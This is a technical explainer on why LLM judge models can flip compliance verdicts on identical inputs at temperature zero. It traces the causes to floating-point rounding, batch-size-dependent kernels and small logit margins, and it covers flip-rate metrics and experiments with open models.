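# Why AI judges can change their verdict on identical inputs at temperature zero

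## What a judge model does and what temperature zero fixes

A judge model is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Companies that train models publish rules for how those models should behave. People read too slowly to check thousands of transcripts against these rules, so researchers give much of the checking to a judge. *SpecEval* (2025) uses judges to score how well models follow the behavior specifications of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A compliance verdict is the judge's decision on whether an output follows a rule.

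In an invented case, a shop's rule for its assistant reads "Never promise a refund." A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the assistant replies, "Send it back and you should see the money within a week." An auditor sends the rule and the transcript to a judge model at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove chance from the output, and the model returns "non-compliant". The auditor sends exactly the same request to the same model again, with the same settings, and it returns "compliant". The case is close because "should" can reasonably be read as a promise or as an expectation, but nothing in the request explains why the verdict changed. A verdict flip is a change of verdict between two calls with identical input and settings.

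### The steps of a judge call

The auditor's software first builds a prompt by filling a template with the rule, the transcript and an instruction about the form of the answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines a judge call by the question, the two candidate responses, the template, and settings such as the model, temperature and response order. In compliance grading, the rule and the transcript replace the question and the responses. Two calls are identical only if all of these match.

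The model processes text as tokens, chunks that average about four characters of English according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. From the prompt, it computes a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. The serving software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new logits for the next position. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

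Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and each token becomes input for the tokens after it. Suppose the judge in the refund case has written "The assistant said the customer should see the money, which", and the two leading candidates for the next word are "amounts" (as in "amounts to a promise") and "stops" (as in "stops short of a promise"). The rest of the reasoning and the verdict will probably be consistent with whichever word is chosen. A flip can therefore begin a hundred words before the verdict, at any position where the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is small. Microsoft warns users of its hosted models that identical calls generally become less deterministic as the permitted reply length increases, which is consistent with this explanation.

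Some templates ask for the verdict before the reasoning. The template printed in full in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) asks for the letter of the best response inside double square brackets, followed by an explanation. If a judge follows this order strictly, repeated runs have very little text in which to diverge before the verdict, but the judge also has no written reasoning to draw on.

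Last, a program has to find the verdict in the reply, and this step can fail by itself. In a pilot study of hosted judges, Ayyagari (*Pinned and Still Unstable*, 2026) could not extract a verdict from about 24% of one judge's replies because they hit the 4,096-token limit first. Ayyagari attributes the overlong replies to the pilot's very small reasoning budget and to repetition loops, a known fault of temperature-zero decoding. Forcing the judge to fill in a fixed form, with the explanation before the verdict, brought the failures close to zero. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, instead uses a second model, GPT-5, to read the verdict out of the judge's free text, which adds another model call that might itself vary.

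### Temperature, greedy decoding and the seed

Temperature enters at the moment of choosing a token. The software turns the logits z into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, and then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose only "amounts" and "stops" are in play, with logits of 2.0 and 1.9. At temperature 1 "amounts" has a probability of 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss. At 0.1 it has 73%, and at 0.01 more than 99.99%. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit. This is greedy decoding.

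The random seed is the starting number from which a generator computes the "random" numbers that pick tokens, so the same seed with the same probabilities gives the same picks. Greedy decoding doesn't pick tokens at random, so the seed has no effect.

Fixing the seed at a higher temperature makes a verdict repeatable but not trustworthy. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" because the auditor sees the same draw every time. They ran three judges 100 times on each question at temperature 0.25, changing only the seed, and computed the agreement among the judges separately for each round. It ranged from 0.167 to 1.00. They extend their criticism to deterministic settings in general. The argument fits greedy decoding less well because greedy decoding does not sample, but an auditor still can't tell from a single greedy verdict how close the runner-up was.

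Temperature zero removes much of the variation. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier test-retest studies as finding the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. But temperature zero cannot guarantee identical logits on every call. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit after the model has computed the logits, and rounding in that computation can shift them slightly. If "amounts" scores slightly higher than "stops" on one call and slightly lower on another, greedy decoding picks a different token each time, and the two replies diverge from there.

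Most auditors reach a judge through a shared endpoint, a hosted service that processes many customers' requests on the same machines. The server groups requests that arrive around the same time into a batch and runs them through the model together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a server can be deterministic, in that the same complete set of requests always gives the same outputs, and still look random to each customer, who controls only one request in the set. Other customers' traffic changes the batch size, and standard kernels, the low-level programs that each carry out one operation such as a matrix multiplication, can give slightly different numbers for different batch sizes. Two identical requests can therefore be computed differently. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), about a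 widely used program for serving models, likewise names varying batch size as the largest source of the problem.

The companies that sell access to models do not promise identical responses to identical inputs. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* states that temperature 0 always selects the most probable token, but it calls the resulting responses only "mostly deterministic". Anthropic notes in its programming kit's documentation that results at temperature 0.0 will not be fully deterministic. OpenAI offers a seed and a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when the company alters the configuration behind the service, but says there is still a small chance that responses will differ when both match. Microsoft offers the same two features but describes some variation as "not uncommon" even when both match, which is a noticeably weaker assurance than OpenAI's.

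An auditor may also be wrong to believe that a call ran at temperature zero. Anthropic rejects any non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 with an error message, and Braintrust, a vendor of evaluation software, reports that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward accept a temperature only with reasoning switched off. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, its service ignores a temperature sent to that model without returning an error. The client library Agno had a bug with the same effect. According to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), the library treated an explicit 0 as a blank field, so the call ran at the default, near 1.0. Ordinary random sampling explains verdict flips in such calls. *Jagged Judges* sets temperature zero where the model accepts it and uses the default elsewhere, so its nine judges did not necessarily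 all run under the same decoding rule.

### Other kinds of inconsistency

Judges are inconsistent in several ways unrelated to repeating a call, and the literature often reports these alongside flips.

Different judges disagree with each other. *BMMS* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 40 probes and found that it broke hard constraints in its own specification 35.0% of the time under the study's main judge, 22.5% under a Google judge and 42.5% under an OpenAI judge. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three judges grade 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the specification. Some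 of the disagreement between judges reflects consistent differences in strictness. In *SpecEval*, gemini-2.0-flash was the most permissive judge across nearly every model and specification, and gpt-4.1 was the strictest. Making inference deterministic would not reduce this disagreement, because two perfectly repeatable judges can still differ from each other.

A judge may also react to wording or order. Yagubyan rewrote the judge's template without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. *Jagged Judges* runs three separate tests on the same items: ten identical repeats, ten repeats with a different random string of 64 characters added to the system prompt, and a swap in the order of two opposing arguments. Only the identical repeats can show a flip in the strict sense, because the other two tests change the input. The study's headline range for these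 tests is 2% to 9% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, but this averages all three tests and so is not a flip rate. Yagubyan's main experiment has a similar problem, because it shuffles the order of the responses between trials and runs at temperature 1.

The provider may also replace the model itself. Ayyagari compared two successive versions of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they ordered about 5 of 45 pairs of candidate models differently. An auditor could mistake such a change for a flip when using a general model name that the provider switches to a new version without notice. OpenAI's fingerprint is meant to reveal changes on the provider's side, and Ayyagari checked that the version reported by the service stayed constant throughout the main runs. The transcript must also stay fixed, because an auditor who asks the target model for a fresh answer each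 time measures the target's variation along with the judge's. Ayyagari therefore generated the candidates' answers once and stored them.

### Measuring flips

Suppose the auditor repeats the refund call ten times and gets "non-compliant" seven times and "compliant" three times. The ten verdicts form 45 pairs, of which 7 × 3 = 21 contain one of each verdict. The pairwise flip rate for this item is therefore 21/45, or 46.7%. This rate estimates how often a second call would contradict the first. Averaging it over all items gives the rate for the judge.

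The minority share is the fraction of calls that differ from the item's most common verdict, here three out of ten, or 30%. Ayyagari uses "flip rate" for the pairwise figure, while Yagubyan uses it for the minority share. A reader who compares the two papers without noticing this would take the two figures for the same ten calls as evidence of two quite different judges.

The waver fraction is the share of items on which the verdict changed at least once. It ignores how evenly the calls split, so the refund item counts as one wavering item. *LLM4Trust* (2026) uses the same idea over five runs, calls it the "Inconsistency Rate", and counts any difference between outputs as a change.

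| Split of ten calls | Disagreeing pairs | Pairwise flip rate | Minority share | Wavers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 of 45 | 0% | 0% | no |
| 9–1 | 9 of 45 | 20.0% | 10% | yes |
| 7–3 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 30% | yes |
| 5–5 | 25 of 45 | 55.6% | 50% | yes |

If a judge's verdicts are unanimous on nine of ten items and split 7 to 3 on the tenth, its pairwise flip rate is 4.7%, its minority share 3% and its waver fraction 10%. Ayyagari also reports the pairwise flip rate among wavering items alone, which is 46.7% here. Multiplying it by the waver fraction gives the overall 4.7%. Reporting the two factors separately distinguishes a judge that occasionally changes its verdict on many items from one whose verdicts are nearly random on a few.

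The waver fraction grows with the number of calls. Suppose each call on an item independently has a 10% chance of returning the less common verdict. The chance of seeing both verdicts is then 18% with two calls, 41% with five, 65% with ten and more than 99% with fifty, while the expected pairwise flip rate is 18% however many calls are made. (Real calls may not be independent, since requests sent close together can meet similar traffic on the server.) Waver fractions from five runs and from fifty are therefore not comparable, and a judge that never wavered in five runs may still do so in the sixth.

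## Theory: how rounding can change a verdict

Computers store most fractional numbers to a fixed number of significant digits, so many of the additions inside a language model produce slightly rounded results. The same additions in the same order always give the same result, so a verdict can change only if the arithmetic differs between two calls, for example because a different batch size has changed the order of the additions.

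### Floating-point numbers and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a sign, a mantissa (its significant digits) and an exponent that sets where the point goes. Thinking Machines Lab explains rounding with decimal numbers that keep three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but only three digits fit, so the computer stores 1250, as if it had added 20 instead of 23.4.

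Models use the binary equivalent. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three formats. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while FP16 and bfloat16 use 16. Bfloat16 covers about the same range as FP32 but has only 7 mantissa bits. With m mantissa bits, the numbers between 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ⁺¹ are 2ᵏ⁻ᵐ apart, so the gaps widen as the numbers grow.

| Format | Mantissa bits | Spacing from 1 to 2 | Spacing from 16 to 32 | Spacing from 256 to 512 |
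|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 | 2 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0156 | 0.25 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 | 0.000031 |

Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, which means that the grouping of the numbers can change their sum. In bfloat16, for example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers, so 257 has to be rounded. It is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds a tie to the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is 0, which here is 256. Adding the second 1 gives 257 again, which again rounds to 256. If the ones are added first, they make 2, and 256 + 2 is 258, which needs no rounding.

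The order of addition also changes the result with smaller numbers. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In bfloat16 the result is 1.0078 if the two small numbers come first and 1.0 if they don't, while FP32 gives the same result both ways. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the last bits of the FP32 result also depend on the order. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled and added them 10,000 times, and got 102 different sums. The lowest was less than 10⁻¹⁶ below zero.

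A logit is a sum, often of thousands of products. Kernels split this sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and then combine the results. They usually keep the running total in FP32 and round to 16 bits only when they store the result. With an FP32 total, both groupings of 256 + 1 + 1 give 258, so the example exaggerates the error of a real kernel.

Higher precision makes the errors smaller but does not remove them. Suppose an FP32 total comes to 20.06249 when the terms are added in one order and 20.06251 in another. The halfway point between the bfloat16 values 20.0 and 20.125 is 20.0625, so the kernel stores the first total as 20.0 and the second as 20.125, which turns a difference of 0.00002 into one of 0.125.

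Most totals don't fall so close to a halfway point, so storing them removes the difference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. In both 16-bit formats, the gap between the top two logits was identical at about half of the positions. Elsewhere it changed by at least one full step of the format, which was 0.0625 in bfloat16. Storing values in 16 bits therefore erases many small errors and enlarges others.

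### The margin condition

In the refund case, suppose exact arithmetic would give "amounts" a logit of 20.06 and "stops" a logit of 20.00. Both round to 20.0 in bfloat16, so the software breaks the tie with a fixed rule, such as picking the token that comes first in the vocabulary, which may well be "stops". If a different order of addition produces 20.07 for "amounts" instead of 20.06, its logit rounds to 20.125 and the software picks "amounts".

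Yuan and colleagues report a similar real case. In two greedy runs of one model in bfloat16, "know" and "have" were the leading candidates at the same point in the text. In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. It was 0.125 in the first run, which is exactly one bfloat16 step for logits between 16 and 32, and practically zero in the second, which makes it a tie.

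The general condition needs only two quantities. Let g be the margin on the first call, and let g′ be the same difference, between the same two tokens in the same order, on the second call. The perturbation of the gap is δ = g′ − g. The runner-up overtakes the leader when

g + δ < 0, that is, when δ < −g.

A perturbation changes which word ranks first only if it is larger than the margin and has the opposite sign. With a margin of 0.06, a perturbation of −0.05 leaves "amounts" just ahead, −0.07 puts "stops" ahead, and +0.07 widens the lead of "amounts".

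Rounding can also move a third token into first place. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that, except in exact ties, the choice changes if and only if some other token's logit rises relative to the leader's by more than the original gap between them. Exact ties depend on the software's tie-breaking rule. It follows that if no logit moves by more than ε, a margin above 2ε cannot flip, because at worst the leader falls by ε while a rival rises by ε.

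Measured divergences fit the condition closely. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) generated text with the small model Qwen3-0.6B in bfloat16, one token at a time, and compared it with the output of the same model run in three other ways: in a batch of four, with a padded prompt, and with several guessed tokens checked in one pass. The margin was at most 0.375, or three steps of 0.125, at all 296 first divergences, while the median margin over all positions was 3.12. Exact ties accounted for 39.2% of the divergences but only 1.5% of all positions.

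Errors made early in a model feed into every later layer, and *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) concludes that depth amplifies them into chaotic behavior. When Du and colleagues ran the small model TinyLlama in bfloat16 and again in FP16, the error accumulated over its 22 layers was about the same whether or not the two outputs diverged, so the size of the error did not explain the difference. The diverging prompts had much smaller margins between the top two tokens. Of those 59 prompts, 30 were at an exact tie, while the median margin was about 5.9 among the prompts that agreed. Du and colleagues compared number formats rather than repeated calls, but a token flips under the same condition in both cases.

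If perturbations are small, and as likely to be positive as negative whatever the margin, the condition also gives an approximate rate. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives

share of tokens that flip ≈ ρ(0) × (average size of δ) / 2,

where ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero, roughly the share of positions per unit of margin that are very close to a tie. The factor of one half is there because only a shift toward the rival can cause a flip. Felicio worked on compressed models and left exact ties out of the density, so the formula is a rough guide for rounding errors. It still does fairly well on the measurements by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. Their perturbations were eight times larger in bfloat16 than in FP16, which should mean about eight times as many flips. They counted 320 against 45 over 32,640 positions, a ratio of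 about seven.

### One-token verdicts and written reasoning

When a judge answers with a single token, its verdict depends on which has the higher logit, the token that starts "compliant" or the token that starts "non-compliant". If the two logits differ by several units, rounding errors of the size measured above cannot change the verdict.

A judge that reasons first makes hundreds of such comparisons, one for each token. If each token has the same independent chance p of diverging, the chance that two texts of n tokens diverge somewhere is

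1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For example, if p = 0.05% and n = 400, the result is about 18%. Felicio's formula gives this p if, for instance, 2% of positions have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average perturbation is 0.05.

Real values of p can be much higher. When Khan and Kumar R checked four guessed tokens per pass, 32.0% of the texts had diverged from the one-token-at-a-time version by position 64 and 60.0% by position 128. A constant chance of about 0.7% per token would give 37% at position 64 and 60% at position 128, so the simple formula roughly fits the growth. But the model was very small, and the experiment compared two ways of running it that always round differently, whereas two calls to a hosted judge may happen to follow the same arithmetic throughout.

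Number format greatly affects how often long texts diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on a set of mathematics problems under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The model's texts diverged on more than 90% of the problems in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

#### From a different text to a different verdict

Runs whose wording diverges often still end in the same verdict. One may say "the customer should see the money" where the other says "the customer will probably see the money", and both may still find a promise. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS*, citing earlier studies, that final answers often vary much less than wording.

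How much steadier the outcome is than the wording depends on the task. Khan and Kumar R looked at 192 pairs of diverging answers to multiple-choice questions and found a different option letter in only 2. Some of those answers may have named the letter before the texts diverged, so the divergence could not have changed it. In Du and colleagues' comparison of number formats, the programs written by Qwen2.5-3B matched word for word on 26.2% of problems but had the same pass-or-fail result on 97.6%, so about 3% of the differences in wording changed the outcome.

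TinyLlama's answers to school mathematics problems were far less steady. The texts matched on 41% of the problems and the final numbers on 58%, so about 42 of the 59 divergences, or 71%, led to a different number. TinyLlama solved only about 2% of such problems in another run of the study, so it was probably close to guessing, which would make its answers easy to change. A number can also differ in more ways than a compliance verdict, which has only two values.

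When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the margin at the verdict token can be very wide on two calls with the same input, even if the verdicts are opposite. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of judges with four possible verdicts, explains that the reasoning has already settled the verdict by that point, and the verdict token only repeats it. An auditor who wants to know how close the decision was would therefore need the margins in the reasoning, or more calls.

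It isn't obvious whether a one-token judge or a reasoning judge should flip more often. Rounding can change the one-token judge's output only at the verdict token, but in a close case that is enough to flip the verdict. A reasoning judge generates many tokens that rounding could change, though most of those changes would affect only the wording.

#### Why independence is a simplification

The formula gives every token the same, independent chance of diverging. In practice the risk is concentrated at a few positions with small margins, and some prompts have many more of these than others. When Khan and Kumar R checked several tokens at once, 41.1% of school mathematics prompts diverged, compared with 81.4% of easy multiple-choice questions. For the same average chance per token, this unevenness lowers the overall rate. If the average is still 0.05% but all of the risk falls on one item in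 ten, at 0.5% per token, about 87% of the texts for those items diverge and none of the others do. The share over all items then falls from 18% to about 9%.

Errors also carry over from one token to the next, because a model stores intermediate results for each token and reads them again at every later step. Khan and Kumar R tested the effect of these stored results separately. When the stored results came from passes over several tokens but the current step ran one token at a time, the top choice changed at 42 of 5,253 positions. When only the current step ran over several tokens, it changed at 40.

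Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the perturbation as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than fresh random noise on each call, because a kernel repeats its result exactly when its input has the same shape. A hypothetical server might have just two paths, following the first on 70% of calls and the second on 30%, and never switching during a reply. If the two paths produced texts with different verdicts for an item, its verdicts would split about 7 to 3 over ten calls, as in the refund example. Every other item would always get the same verdict. On a real server, the batch can change partway through a reply, so one reply can mix several paths and many more texts are possible.

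### Why flips should gather on borderline items

For a one-token judge, the margin condition implies that a single rounding step may change the verdict when the top two verdicts have almost equal scores. If one verdict scores much higher, rounding is unlikely to change the result because the margin is far larger than any likely perturbation.

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the verdict flips only if the reasoning text diverges between runs and the new text ends in the other verdict. A small margin between two candidate words can occur in the reasoning about any item, so divergence may be nearly as common on clear items as on close ones. But it is more likely to change the verdict on close items. With the shop assistant's "should see the money", a slightly different sentence early in the reasoning can lead to either verdict. If the shop assistant had written "I promise you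 a refund", almost any line of reasoning would end at "non-compliant".

Suppose 18% of the texts diverge in both cases, and a divergence changes the verdict 1% of the time on the clear item and 40% of the time on the close one. The chance that a second call contradicts the first is then 0.18% for the clear item and 7.2% for the close one. The average rate over a test set of mostly clear items would look small even though some verdicts were quite unreliable.

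A transcript is borderline here if the judge is nearly undecided about it, even if people find it easy. The judge may, for example, have trouble with the wording of the rule. It can also reach the same verdict every time on a transcript that people argue about. For judges that reason, the prediction is only a tendency, because a divergence may occasionally lead the judge to overlook a sentence in the transcript and get a clear case wrong.

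### What theory cannot supply

This theory doesn't give the flip rate of any real judge. To calculate it, an auditor would need to know the margin at each token of the judge's replies, the sizes of the perturbations on the machines that serve it, how often traffic moves a request from one arithmetic path to another, and how often a change in the text changes the verdict. Someone who runs an open model locally can measure most of these. A customer of a hosted service can see at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, and has no information about the batch.

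General figures for language models cannot show how often a particular judge will change its verdict, because judges differ too much. Ayyagari called four judges at temperature zero through the same cloud platform and found that their rates of verdict change differed about forty-fold, reaching about 40% on close-call items. The margin condition is consistent with both the lowest and the highest of these rates.

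## Controlled experiments: batch size, precision and hardware

Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can change one condition, such as the batch size, while keeping the prompt, model and decoding rule fixed, and see whether the output changes. Such experiments have largely displaced an older explanation of why outputs vary at temperature zero.

### The thread-order explanation

Most language models run on GPUs, processors with many cores that work at the same time. Suppose 100 cores each hold one number and add it to the same running total, an operation called an atomic add. The total will include every number, but the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, which can differ between runs. Because the order affects the rounding, two identical calls could produce slightly different logits. In Yuan and colleagues' account, the scheduling of parallel threads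 determines the order of the terms in a sum.

In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab argued that this explanation misses the real cause in language models. The passage he quotes as an example of it appears word for word in Yuan and colleagues' paper. The lab's simplest evidence is a short program that multiplies the same two bfloat16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. Every result matched the first bit for bit, even though the GPU computes on many cores at once.

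According to the lab, this works because a typical forward pass, the computation that turns a text into logits, contains no atomic adds. A batch usually involves so many separate sums that each core can compute whole sums by itself. If several cores must share one sum, the kernel can split it into groups, such as five groups of 20 for 100 numbers, and then combine the subtotals in a fixed order. Only one common language-model operation gains much speed from atomic adds, and it is part of training. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of kernels written by language models, also describes unordered additions as uncommon in modern inference. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each of their test texts alone twice before running it in a batch, and the second solo run never changed the top token.

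Joshi and colleagues accept the lab's main point but list atomic operations as a further source of variation. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, running with cuDNN's default attention kernel on an H100 GPU, wrote different texts for the same prompt on repeated greedy runs, with no other request in the batch. At step 280 a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which is one bfloat16 step at that size, and two tokens swapped ranks. When the researchers turned this kernel off, all repeats were identical. They did not trace the variation to atomic adds or any other mechanism inside the kernel, so thread order remains a possible cause in particular kernels.

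### How batch size changes the order of addition

If most kernels repeat exactly, something else has to differ between two identical calls. The lab multiplied the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once by itself and once together with the 2,047 rows below it. In exact arithmetic the other rows cannot affect the first. The two results differed by as much as 1,669, although each version gave the same numbers whenever the lab repeated it. (The size of the difference is a little misleading. The matrices contain numbers up to 1,000, whose products reach a million and largely cancel out.)

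When a language model generates replies, each request in the batch contributes one such row at every step. Kernels divide the work to keep all the cores busy, and the best split depends on the number of rows. Three operations in the forward pass involve long sums.

Normalization rescales the numbers that represent a token, which requires summing their squares. If there are at least as many tokens as cores, each core can compute the entire sum for each token it handles, so the order of addition is the same for 200 tokens as for 2,000. With fewer tokens than cores, some cores would otherwise be idle, so a fast kernel may split each sum among several cores, which changes how the numbers are grouped.

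In matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which is too few to occupy a large GPU, so the kernel may also split the sums inside each tile. Small batches can also change which hardware instruction the software uses. An instruction built for 256 rows would waste most of its work on 32 requests, so the software switches to a smaller one, which may add its products in a different order.

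Attention combines the stored results of all earlier tokens, so its sums have more terms when the text is longer. During generation each request has only one new token, and a few requests cannot use all of a GPU's cores unless the kernel divides the stored text among them. For a text of 1,000 tokens, four cores might take 250 tokens each. In a fuller batch, the kernel might use two parts of 500 or leave the text whole. *God Does Not Play Dice* includes the code of a kernel in which the batch size sets the number of parts.

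The sums in attention can also depend on how the server handles the request itself. In the lab's example, a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens of a text are already stored when 48 new ones arrive. If the kernel processes the two groups separately, it uses three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, instead of the four it would use for all 128 together. Servers often keep results for the beginning of a prompt they have seen before, and a judge's prompts usually begin with the same instructions. A second identical call might therefore reuse results that the first had to compute, which could change how the sums are grouped even if no other customer was using the server.

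Changing the batch size does not always change the arithmetic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared batched runs with running each text alone. For 384-token texts, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. At 512 tokens, none of these batch sizes changed anything, so testing only texts of that length would have missed the effect. On an Apple GPU, the forward pass gave identical bits whatever the batch, so dependence on the batch comes from how programmers wrote the kernels and is not an unavoidable result of floating-point arithmetic.

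*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similarly irregular pattern. In its test, Qwen3-8B received the same prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. The output differed only in the batch of 8, starting at token 58.

### A thousand completions of one prompt

The lab also tested how much the text of a reply can vary. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. Among the 1,000 replies, there were 80 different texts.

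All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 replies make up at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so at least 72 texts continued with "Queens, New York" and diverged later.

The most common text appeared 78 times, so each reply matched at most 77 of the other 999, and at least 92% of all pairs of replies differed somewhere. This rate counts any difference in wording, and the first split did not change the facts, since Queens is part of New York City. A judge checking whether the reply gave Feynman's birthplace correctly would presumably accept both versions.

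With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This comparison is the strongest part of the test because it links the variation to the kernels rather than to some unknown feature of the server. The figure of 80 different texts is less useful to an auditor because it comes from one prompt and one model, at the batch sizes that the lab's own requests happened to produce. A different prompt or a busier server could produce many more texts or far fewer.

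### Twelve configurations and three number formats

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (the L40S and the A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each configuration in bfloat16, FP16 and FP32. Two of the four models were reasoning models, limited to 32,768 tokens per answer, and the other two were limited to 2,048. All four used greedy decoding on mathematics and programming problems.

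The table gives the results for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. Accuracy spread is the standard deviation of the score over the 12 configurations, in percentage points. Length spread is the standard deviation of the answer length in tokens, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy spread: bfloat16 / FP16 / FP32 | Length spread: bfloat16 / FP16 / FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
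| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

The "up to 9% variation in accuracy" that Yuan and colleagues report in their summary is the 9.15 in the table. With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, so this spread amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's spread in bfloat16 was 1.04 points, or about five problems.

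Scores on MATH500 were steady even though 99.6% of this model's texts diverged somewhere among the 12 configurations. A score can also stay steady when individual answers change, because a problem that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right. In the same way, an auditor's overall compliance rate could stay the same while the verdicts on particular transcripts changed.

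FP32 removed nearly all of the spread in accuracy, but some texts still diverged. For the first reasoning model on MATH500, Yuan and colleagues report that 2.2% of texts diverged in the body of their paper, but 5.8% in the appendix. On the hardest programming problems, 24% of one reasoning model's texts and 30% of the other's still diverged in FP32, although accuracy varied by only about half a point. FP16 was less dependable than FP32. It helped the non-reasoning models a good deal, but on AIME the second reasoning model's accuracy varied more in FP16 than in bfloat16.

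In bfloat16 the texts also diverged early. On MATH500, the average position of the first difference among the 12 configurations ranged from token 38 to token 104 depending on the model, compared with 268 to 463 in FP16. A judge that writes a paragraph of reasoning before its verdict would often get past the bfloat16 range but might not reach the FP16 range.

Yuan and colleagues then examined each condition separately by measuring how much the probability of the top token varied. For the first reasoning model on MATH500 in bfloat16, this variation was about 9% higher with batches of 8 than with batches of 32, and about 8% higher on the A100 than on the L40S. Using 2 GPUs instead of 4 usually reduced the variation on the L40S but often didn't on the A100. Switching from bfloat16 to FP16 had a much larger effect, cutting the variation to about a seventh.

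The model, the prompts and the decoding rule were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the hardware, the batch and the number format. The experiment is good evidence about causes, but it was not designed to measure how often the answer changes when a call is repeated. Each configuration produced one answer per problem, and a problem counted as diverging if any of its 12 answers differed from the others. Two calls to a single server would not normally switch from two A100s to four L40S cards, although a company with many servers might send the calls to different machines.

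### Later experiments with open models

Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured how often batching changes a single token. They ran five open models on requests in larger batches, compared the outputs with a deterministic reference run, and counted only positions before the two texts diverged. The token changed at 0.3% to 1.3% of these positions, and at 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500. If that 0.48% chance were the same at every token, about 62% of 200-token replies would diverge.

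In four of the five models, the two competing tokens were always ranked close together, with the reference token in the top three of the batched run. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model with the largest accuracy spread in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. In about 10% of its divergences, the reference token ranked below the top 50, which a near-tie between two leading tokens cannot explain.

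Chu and colleagues found little sign that rounding errors build up as a text gets longer, which Yuan and colleagues had suggested as the reason long chains of reasoning vary so much. The stored results for earlier tokens stayed about equally close to the reference until the first token changed. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference then jumped more than 40-fold, because the two runs were now processing different words. On this evidence, long replies diverge mainly because they contain more close choices, and a late token is not much more exposed to rounding than an early one.

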